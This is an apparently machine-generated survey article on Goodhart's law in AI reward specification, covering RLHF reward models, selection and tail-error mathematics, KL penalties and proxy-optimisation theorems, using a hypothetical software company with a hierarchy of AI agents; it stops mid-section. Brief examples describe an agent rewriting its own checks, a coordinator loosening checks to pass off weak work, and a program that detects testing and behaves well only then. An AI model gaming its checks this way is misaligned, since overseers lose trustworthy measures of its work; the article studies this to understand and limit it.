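# Goodhart's law in hierarchical reward specification: how a supervisor's signal fails as AI systems become more capable

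## What is a proxy objective, and how does a hierarchy of supervisors set one?

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, and social scientists have since applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems with a numerical reward that nearly always stands in for something the developers cannot write down or observe. The problem is more complicated when the supervisor that sets the reward is itself an AI system, trained on a reward that somebody else set.

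### Three statements of the law

In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed the money supply. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain part of that, but the breakdown was worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity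 will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation.

The version most people quote is shorter and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, and one of its examples is the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

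The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law before Goodhart and independently of him, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the social processes it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was an American school programme that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items, so the scores stopped measuring achievement and the teaching suffered.

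Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims, although writers often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two variables, and it leaves open why the relationship collapses. Campbell's is about people with a stake in the result, and it adds that the activity itself is damaged. Strathern's omits the word "tend" and the second variable, which makes it memorable but too strong if taken literally, since a firm that sets targets for its test results will usually still get better software than a firm that tests nothing. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) returns to the 1975 wording and applies it to prediction models, such as those lenders use to allocate credit, when people can alter the models' input data.

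### True goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

The true goal, G, is what the supervisor wants, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. The proxy, M, is the measurable quantity that is rewarded instead. The supervisor is the person, institution or AI model whose judgement or rule produces the reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this using a set of possible states of the world. The goal G and the proxy M each assign a real number to every state. The supervisor does not know G well enough to act on it, so it picks a threshold c and permits only states where M is at least c. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs or behaviour for a high M. The simplest way to apply it is to raise c, but taking the best of n attempts or training for longer also applies it. In their sense, a Goodhart effect occurs when this selection makes the statistical relationship between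 M and G collapse.

Supervisors use proxies because they have little choice. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that ranking options requires a single scale, which somebody has to build with limited time and resources. Journal editors would like to know whether a result will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information does not exist yet. Similarly, software developers can run tests in minutes but need years to learn how reliable the software is.

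An inexact proxy can be harmless if it puts options in the same order as the true objective. If M were always five points higher than G, for example, a supervisor choosing by M would always choose correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. Suppose one program passes 97% of its tests and crashes every month, while another passes 95% and crashes once a year. The first scores higher on M and the second scores higher on G, so a supervisor who can see only M will pick the wrong one.

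### How developers turn judgements into a reward

The best-known way to build M for chatbots and similar systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and here the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Wang and colleagues describe the standard procedure.

First, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices. They then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

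$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own.

In the last step the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, subject to a penalty for drifting too far from where it began:

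$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and strong optimisation pushes the language model towards other kinds, for which the reward model's scores are less reliable.

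In this recipe, the raters' choices stand in for what the developers want, and the reward model stands in for the raters' choices. Raters may favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and a reward model that learns this preference will reward those features whether or not the answer is right. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper but introduces the judge's own blind spots.

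For mathematics and programming, developers can often compute the reward with an automatic check instead of a reward model. A unit test, for instance, runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Such checks are more objective than a rater's opinion on what they test, but they test very little. Wang and colleagues note that a model that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning can earn the same reward as one that worked the answer out.

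### A chain of scores in a software company

Suppose a company's goal, G, is reliable software, meaning software that keeps working for its customers for years, including on inputs that nobody foresaw. The company cannot score G directly, so its engineers write 400 tests, and a simple program acts as the grader, giving each finished build a score, M₁, equal to the share of tests it passes. The company trains a coordinating AI on M₁. The coordinator writes little of the code itself. It splits each project into sub-tasks (a login page, a payments module, a database), assigns each one to another AI agent, and decides how to score that agent's work. For example, the payments agent gets a score, M₂, equal to the number of the module's own checks it passes.

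Each step down the hierarchy introduces a proxy. Between the company and the coordinator, M₁ stands in for reliability, and its 400 tests cover only the failures that the engineers thought of. Between the coordinator and the payments agent, M₂ stands in for whatever the coordinator needs from that module, and the coordinator's training has rewarded it only for a high M₁. The payments agent is therefore working toward a proxy for a proxy, and either one can fail separately. M₂ fails as a proxy for M₁ if the module passes all its own checks but breaks the build when combined with the login page. M₁ fails as a proxy for G if the finished build passes all 400 tests but loses customers' orders on a busy day. Replacing the simple grader with a reward model would add another proxy inside the grader.

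This arrangement is called hierarchical reward specification. Each level sets the score used to train or judge the level below, starting from one supervisor at the top. The coordinator might use M₂ to retrain the payments agent, or it might ask for five versions of the module and keep the one with the highest M₂. Both put optimisation pressure on M₂. Training the coordinator on M₁ does not guarantee that it will pursue M₁ as an aim of its own, because training selects behaviour that has scored well, and different aims could produce the same behaviour.

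Distributed alternatives, which have no single controlling score, come in three kinds. An arrangement may have many evaluators. For example, the company could commission several independent test suites and a few human reviewers, and require a build to satisfy all of them. It may instead have many principals, meaning parties whose wishes count in their own right. Customers, a security regulator and the company might each reward the coordinator by its own standards. Or it may have many agents that check or compete with one another, as when one agent writes the payments module and a rival earns its reward by breaking it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists diversification among the ways to limit the gaming of a metric, which gives some reason to expect these designs to help. The boundary is not sharp, because a company that averages its test suites into one number has a single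 controlling score again. Braganza goes further and treats any competition with consistent winners as having an implicit proxy, which is whatever it takes to win.

### Four ways for the proxy and the goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what causes the collapse.

| Variant | Definition | Example from the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high M also selects for the difference between M and G. | The company ships the top scorer of fifty builds, and part of that build's lead is luck in which inputs the tests happened to try. |
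| Extremal | Selection pushes M to values where its old relationship with G no longer holds. | Up to a 90% pass rate, more passes meant fewer crashes; the last few points come from code that fits the test inputs so closely that it handles other inputs badly. |
| Causal | The supervisor's own intervention breaks the link between M and G. | Managers notice that products with high pass rates crash less, so they delete the tests that fail most often; the rate rises and the code stays the same. |
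| Adversarial | An agent whose goals differ from the supervisor's causes the collapse. | The payments agent, whose score counts passed checks, rewrites the checks. |

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, and people often confuse them. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short announcement of the taxonomy, separates them by using height as a proxy for basketball skill. In its example, the best player is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. This is a regressional effect, since height is only part of skill. The tallest person on record reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. At such extreme heights, the usual link between being tall and playing well no longer holds, which makes the effect extremal.

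Causal effects require the supervisor to act on the system as well as choose from it, and adversarial effects require a second party. Campbell's law describes an adversarial effect. The four kinds of effect often occur together, and an agent can produce an adversarial failure by deliberately causing one of the other three.

In a hierarchy, how a failure is classified also depends on which level one considers. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. They class the failure as causal if the teacher relies on the grades to guide the teaching, and as adversarial if someone else uses the grades to judge the teacher. The coordinating AI is in both positions, because it supervises the payments agent and is itself an agent of the company. If it loosens the checks on the payments module, it spoils its own measure of the payments agent's work, which is a causal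 failure. The same change may also be an adversarial failure for the company, if the coordinating AI is using it to pass off weak work as finished.

### Optimisation pressure and capability

Capability is what a system can do, and it can vary separately from optimisation pressure, which is how hard anyone is optimising the system. The company could apply heavy pressure to a weak coding agent by asking for 10,000 versions of a module and keeping the one that scores best. Or it could ask a very strong agent for one version and accept it, which applies almost no pressure at that stage. The 10,000 weak attempts will include some lucky passes and perhaps a few accidental exploits, but they are very unlikely to include a program that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then. The strong agent could write that program on its first attempt, if anything in its training had inclined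 it to.

Much of the literature conflates optimisation pressure with capability, partly because longer training usually increases both. Wang and colleagues describe a ladder of reward hacking (getting a high M in ways that do not serve G) that runs from padding and flattery to tampering with the tests themselves. They attribute the progression to rising optimisation pressure in one place and to rising capability in another. These are separate hypotheses with different remedies. A larger KL penalty, a shorter training run or fewer samples all reduce pressure, but none removes an ability the model had before the training began. A company that halves its coordinator's training on M₁ may therefore still have a coordinator that can tell a test from a customer.

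## Why does selecting for a high score also select for error?

Even a system that cannot cheat will disappoint a supervisor who picks outputs by an inexact score. Manheim and Garrabrant model this effect, regressional Goodhart, in one line:

$$M = G + X$$

The error X is everything in the score M apart from the true value G. One of the software company's builds can score high because of a high G, a high X or some of each. The company sees only M, so the builds it keeps for their high scores tend to be high in both G and X.

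### How much of a high score is real

Suppose G and X are independent, so that knowing how good a build is tells you nothing about its error. Suppose also that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σ_G² and σ_X². A build has scored m. The likelihood that its true value is g, and its error therefore m − g, is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

$$e^{-g^2/2\sigma_G^2} \times e^{-(m-g)^2/2\sigma_X^2}$$

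The product is largest where g/σ_G² equals (m − g)/σ_X². As a function of g it is itself a bell curve, so its peak is also its average. Solving for g gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, m$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between builds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately for any distribution of error, as long as G is normal and the error stays within a narrow enough range.

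Now let G and X each have a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning build scores about 4.6. About 2.3 of that is the build's true value, and the other 2.3 is error. If the company could see G and select on it directly, it would get a build with a true value of about 3.2.

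| Builds to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the company could select on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score exceeds the true value by more in each successive row, but the true value also keeps rising. Progress is slow because extreme values of a normal distribution are rare. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n), and doubling that bound requires raising n to the fourth power. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound in its analysis of best-of-n selection.

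In this model, more selection never makes the true result worse. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and because the true reward in their experiments did eventually fall, they infer that another kind of error was present. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) also finds that choosing the maximum when the error is normally distributed reproduces the shortfall but cannot make the true reward decline.

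### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this exaggeration the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate for each option is unbiased, with an error of standard deviation 1, but an analyst who picks the highest estimate overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

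*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse affects the forecast and that the decision itself may be fine. A company that only wants the best build available may therefore still choose well, but the error matters more if the score also decides whether to ship at all. Suppose customers need a true value of at least 3. Under the assumptions above, a build that scores 4.6 has only about a one-in-six chance of meeting that requirement, even though its score is well above 3.

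The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever one measures best. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), when the system tests its candidates on fresh data, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where h² is the real share of the variation in measured gains, σ is the standard deviation of those measurements, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. (Put in 0.5, 1.41 and 3.24 and the answer is the 2.3 from the table.) Setting a minimum for acceptance makes the bias worse when most proposals are harmful. Take a change that really costs one point, measured with an error of standard deviation 1, and a system that accepts anything with a positive measured gain. About one such change in six gets through. Those that do look like improvements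 of half a point, so the measurement is off by 1.5.

The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, using the formula above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the form that seems easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" If every build's score is equally noisy, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the company ships the same build but expects less of it. If the noise differs, shrinking can change the choice. Suppose the builds' true values have a standard deviation of 1. One build scores 4 on a quick test whose error has a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 3 on a thorough test whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The shrunken scores are 0.8 and 2.4, so the company should ship the second build.

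Manheim and Garrabrant, however, call this form the most fundamental and say nobody can avoid it. Both descriptions are fair, because shrinking corrects the forecast from 4.6 to 2.3 but can't recover the 0.9 that the company lost because it couldn't see G. Only a more accurate score can do that, such as one averaged over several evaluators whose errors are independent. Shrinking also requires the company to know the size of the errors and the shape of their distribution, and the shape matters a great deal.

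### Is this too mild to be Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart at all, because the score was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse at the top of its range. On this view, regressional Goodhart is just the obvious point that imperfect measurement prevents perfect optimisation.

For independent normal error, the objection is mostly right. An extra point of M brings half a point of G at a score of 4.6, just as it does at a score of 1, so the regularity the supervisor relies on has not collapsed. But the score becomes less useful for ranking the top builds. In the worked example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all builds and only about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. The post acknowledges this but treats it as a technicality, which seems reasonable as long as the top builds are better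 than the rest.

But the effect is mild here because of the assumption that the error is normally distributed. Under other, equally simple assumptions, the same model M = G + X gives severe results.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, and the important question is how quickly it thins out. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Compare an error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, a power law. About half of the errors beyond 4 are also beyond 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail thins out more slowly than every exponential curve, or formally if

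$$e^{tx}\, P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

and light-tailed otherwise.

How a very high total is likely to arise depends on how its two terms are distributed. If two standard normal quantities add up to 10, an even split of 5 and 5 is far more likely than 10 and 0, because probability falls so steeply with distance from zero. With power laws, the uneven split is more likely. If two quantities each exceed x with probability 1/x³, the chance that a given one exceeds 100 is one in a million, while the chance that both exceed 50 is about one in 16 billion. A huge total is therefore nearly always one huge term plus one ordinary one. When errors have a heavy tail and true values have a light one, the huge term is the error, and the top-scoring output is an ordinary one that the scorer badly overrated.

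*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both halves of this when the true value G and the error X are independent. The paper models optimisation as keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and G has no upper bound, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's, the expected true value returns to the average for all outputs.

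A rare bug in the grader can make the expected true value of the winning build fall back as more builds are compared. If the grader in the worked example mistakenly gives one build in 1,000 a 100-point bonus, regardless of quality, the highest-scoring of 10 builds still has an expected true value of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.6. Among 1,000 builds, at least one has probably received the bonus and will win whatever its quality, so the expected true value drops to about 1.0. Among 10,000, about ten have the bonus, and choosing among them by score starts to help again. If the errors had a truly heavy tail, there would be no such recovery, because comparing more builds would keep turning up rarer and larger mistakes.

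El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model to study the correlation between M and G among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation goes to zero and strong when it turns negative. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected true value rises to a plateau, after which a higher score gives no further information about true value. If the error follows a power law, the expected true value rises and then falls back to its starting average, and the correlation turns negative along the way. This happens because a power-law error that has to exceed a large value tends to overshoot it in proportion to that value. A low-quality build needs a larger error to pass a given score threshold, so when it passes, it tends to pass by more.

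They also give a rough guide to how selective a supervisor can safely be in the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, keeping less than about the top half may be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to a goal with a fixed upper limit. When G also follows a power law, selection can be much stricter before it becomes counterproductive, and if G has a heavier tail than the error, the score remains an excellent guide at the extremes.

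### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. A build that special-cases the test inputs has a large positive error and poor reliability, and it has both for the same reason. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They also redefine the terms, mostly according to what happens to the goal itself as selection becomes ever stronger:

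| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among top scorers | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The worked example is benign by these definitions. A light-tailed goal with independent power-law error counts as weak, because the true value only returns to average, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang called this case strong.

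Majka and El-Mhamdi first let G and X be jointly normal with covariance c. For high thresholds m, and provided that G varies more than X,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\sigma_G^2 + c}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}\, m$$

If true value has variance 4, error has variance 1, and their covariance is c, each extra point on the threshold brings 0.8 points of true value when c is 0, about 0.71 when c is 1, and 1 point when c is −1. Negative covariance helps because the scorer underrates good outputs, so an output that scores highly anyway must be very good. True value rises with the threshold in all three cases, and from this they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

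Even normally distributed error can do harm if its spread changes with the true value, G. A joint normal distribution excludes this case, because it lets the average error vary with G but keeps the spread the same. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers normal error whose spread is greatest at one particular true value. Under unlimited best-of-n selection, the winner's true value converges on that value. If the noisiest outputs are the bad ones, the result is worse than picking at random. This happens because doubling the spread of the error makes an extreme score far more likely, whereas a better output only reduces the error needed to reach that score by a fixed amount. In one of the paper's simulations, the true value dropped 1.9 points from its peak and ended below random choice.

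*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a version in which answers are simply right or wrong. Right answers score higher on average by a margin d, but the scores of wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, by an amount s. Taking the best of n first helps and then hurts, and the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

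$$n^{*} = e^{\,d^2/2s^2}$$

With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples, and halving s to 0.25 moves it to about 3,000. The scores are normally distributed in both cases, so light tails alone do not protect a supervisor.

Heavy-tailed error can do more damage when it depends on the true value, G. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, G is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur almost only when G is close to zero. Selection then drives G to zero, its minimum, which makes this the strong form. G falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in their construction an error of a given size then requires an even worse output. With independent error, a heavier tail did more damage. If the density of errors falls off as 1/x³, outputs scoring above 100 have an expected true value of about 0.0001, and if it falls off as 1/x⁴, about 0.000001.

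El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a more extreme example, in which G has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail gets thicker as outputs get worse. Strong enough selection sends the expected true value to minus infinity. A supervisor who checked the error's average and variance at every level of G would find nothing wrong.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

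Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, the usual protection against an unreliable reward model, can fail when the starting model's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. For any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is a model that exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof builds such a model. Suppose the starting model's output earns a reward above x with probability 1/x³. The new model copies the old one, except that its probability of producing an output with a reward above some large t is 10/t. That raises the average reward by more than 10. With t at 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t at a million, it is about 0.0003, because the new model produces an extreme output only once in 100,000 times. The developer can make the divergence as small as they like by raising t, which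 makes the extreme outputs rarer and their rewards higher. If the starting rewards had an exponential tail instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

A corollary shows that if the true value, G, is light-tailed and the new model differs very little from the old one, then the average of G also changes very little. The model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than it did at the start, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, which is that training achieved nothing of value, and leaves open whether it did harm. This part of the theory does not assume that G and X are independent, so the usual objection does not apply.

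A better objection is that the theorem only shows that such models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which makes real gains possible. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. There, a model that already earns most of its reward from rare errors can make those errors more extreme without changing the KL divergence by letting its ordinary quality fall. It loses less reward this way than by making the errors less often.

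A different penalty may close the gap. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs that have become many times more likely. In the construction above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 when t is 1,000 to about 18 when t is a million, so the penalty grows further into the tail. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence bounds the reward for a range of tails that are heavy but lighter than a power law. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. Best-of-n selection avoids this particular failure because it can make any output at most n times more likely.

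### The tails of actual reward models

Whether this threatens current systems depends on how the errors of real reward models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chat model's text. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random text were also roughly normal.

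Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for a KL divergence of more than 13, which is a very poor trade-off. Taking the best of 1,000 samples produces a KL divergence of about 6. They found no sign that the catastrophic case applies to these reward models.

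The evidence is indirect, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the score M, while the theorems on selection are about the tail of the error X. A light-tailed M usually means a light-tailed X, though heavy tails in G and X could cancel. If errors are light-tailed and independent, the true reward should never fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that the outputs that most inflate the score also have features people dislike. They also allow that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails. On current evidence, dependence seems the more serious worry, since it doesn't require an unusual distribution and the examples above with normal distributions show that a small amount is enough.

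Gui and colleagues avoid the indirectness by using problems with checkable answers and measuring how often a reward model's very top-ranked answers are correct. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures in the tail were rare, and all of them were in code generation. That is reassuring about the selection budgets they could test, which in this data went no higher than 32 answers per prompt. It is little evidence about larger budgets, because the best of n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking. In their simulations, one heavy-tailed error distribution that closely resembles a normal one gave steady improvement up to 512 samples, although in theory the true value must eventually fall.

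## When does more optimisation make the true result worse?

Overoptimisation means optimising a score M so hard that performance on the true goal G starts to fall. Either heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on quality can cause it. Extremal Goodhart is a more general cause, in which the relationship between M and G no longer holds at extreme scores. This can happen in two ways.

### An oversimplified model and a change of regime

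The relationship may fail because the supervisor's model of it was always too simple. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Suppose the true value of an answer of x hundred words is 6x − x², and the training data contains only answers up to 200 words long. In that range the straight line M = 4x fits fairly well, and at 200 words both formulas give 8. At 300 words the true value peaks at 9, while the line predicts 12. At 600 words the true value is zero, while the line predicts 24.

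The relationship may also fail because the system starts to behave differently (a change of regime). A database gets faster with each record it keeps in memory, until the memory fills up. Then it has to move data to and from the disk, which slows it drastically. A score that counts the records in memory would track speed very well up to that limit and very badly beyond it.

These two failures need different precautions. The curve for answer length already bends below 200 words (a 100-word answer is worth 5, and the line predicts 4), so more data or a more flexible model could reveal the problem. But no measurement taken below the memory limit would reveal the slowdown. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and calls the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Such a sharp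 change is more typical of a change of regime than of an oversimplified model, which can go wrong gradually.

### A rare output with a high score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out in full. A model can produce three outputs:

| Output | Chance of being sampled | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
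| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which the third output has a lot of. The proxy looks excellent on ordinary samples, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. Someone who checked a dozen samples would probably not see the third output.

Now suppose we draw n samples and keep the one with the highest proxy score. We keep the third output whenever it appears among the samples, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. We keep the second only if all n samples are the second, which has probability 0.49ⁿ.

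| Samples | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few extra samples mostly reduce the chance of selecting the second output. Later ones mostly raise the chance of selecting the third, and with enough samples the average quality falls to 0.4. This is worse than choosing at random, because the top-scoring output is also the worst one. In the earlier example of a grader with a rare bug, the bonus went to builds regardless of their quality, so the result fell back only to about average.

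Gans's own calculation, for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, has the same limit. The trained model's average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.40 when the penalty weight β is reduced from 0.02 to 0.002.

### What happens to features that the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world whose state has several features. The supervisor wants more of each feature, but the proxy rewards only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.

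One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The supervisor cares about four features, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that each feature starts at 4, for a total of 16, that none can fall below zero, and that the designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first the system has spare resources, so it can raise each rewarded feature to about 5.8 without touching the others, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 for each rewarded feature and zero for each of the others, a total of 14.1.

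Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this end point is general. Every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum whenever the optimisation settles on a final state. Otherwise, the system could slightly lower an omitted feature without reducing the proxy score, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy rewards. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final.

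This theorem alone does not establish harm, since the rewarded features might be worth the sacrifice. A second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every feature, combined with costs that do not shrink, are typically enough to satisfy it. Compactness holds exactly when optimising any such proxy drives true utility below every given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

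Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. An example shows why it is too weak. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The optimiser ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world started with 3 of each, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the first goes badly. Much of the theorem's result depends on its proviso about how far a feature can fall.

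The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a lower bound. For example, Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states does not change and the optimiser still ends in the same corner, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in any feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Proxy optimisation pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, so it then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Proxy optimisation then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds when the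 world starts with 3 of each feature and fails when it starts with 2.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but a supervisor can still use it to ask whether anything unmeasured is so important that no measured gain could make up for losing it completely. For the software company, the security of customers' data is probably that important. If none of the 400 tests covers it, the company has reason to worry about heavy optimisation even if the pass rate has been a good guide so far.

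These results describe the long run, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the decline begins. They also assume that the optimiser can trade any feature for any other, subject only to the resource limit, which is often untrue. Code that mishandles unusual inputs tends to fail ordinary tests too, so a weak coding agent has trouble neglecting unusual inputs while still passing the tests. Separating features that normally go together takes skill, so a proxy that works for a weak system may fail for a more capable one.

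### Why no proxy comes with a guarantee

A proxy is unhackable if changes in behaviour that raise the expected proxy reward never lower the expected true reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in any environment and for any true reward, only trivial proxies, such as a constant, are unhackable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites this result and explains it geometrically.

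A system's behaviour can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each possible behaviour is a point, and together these points form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and behaviours further in that direction earn more reward.

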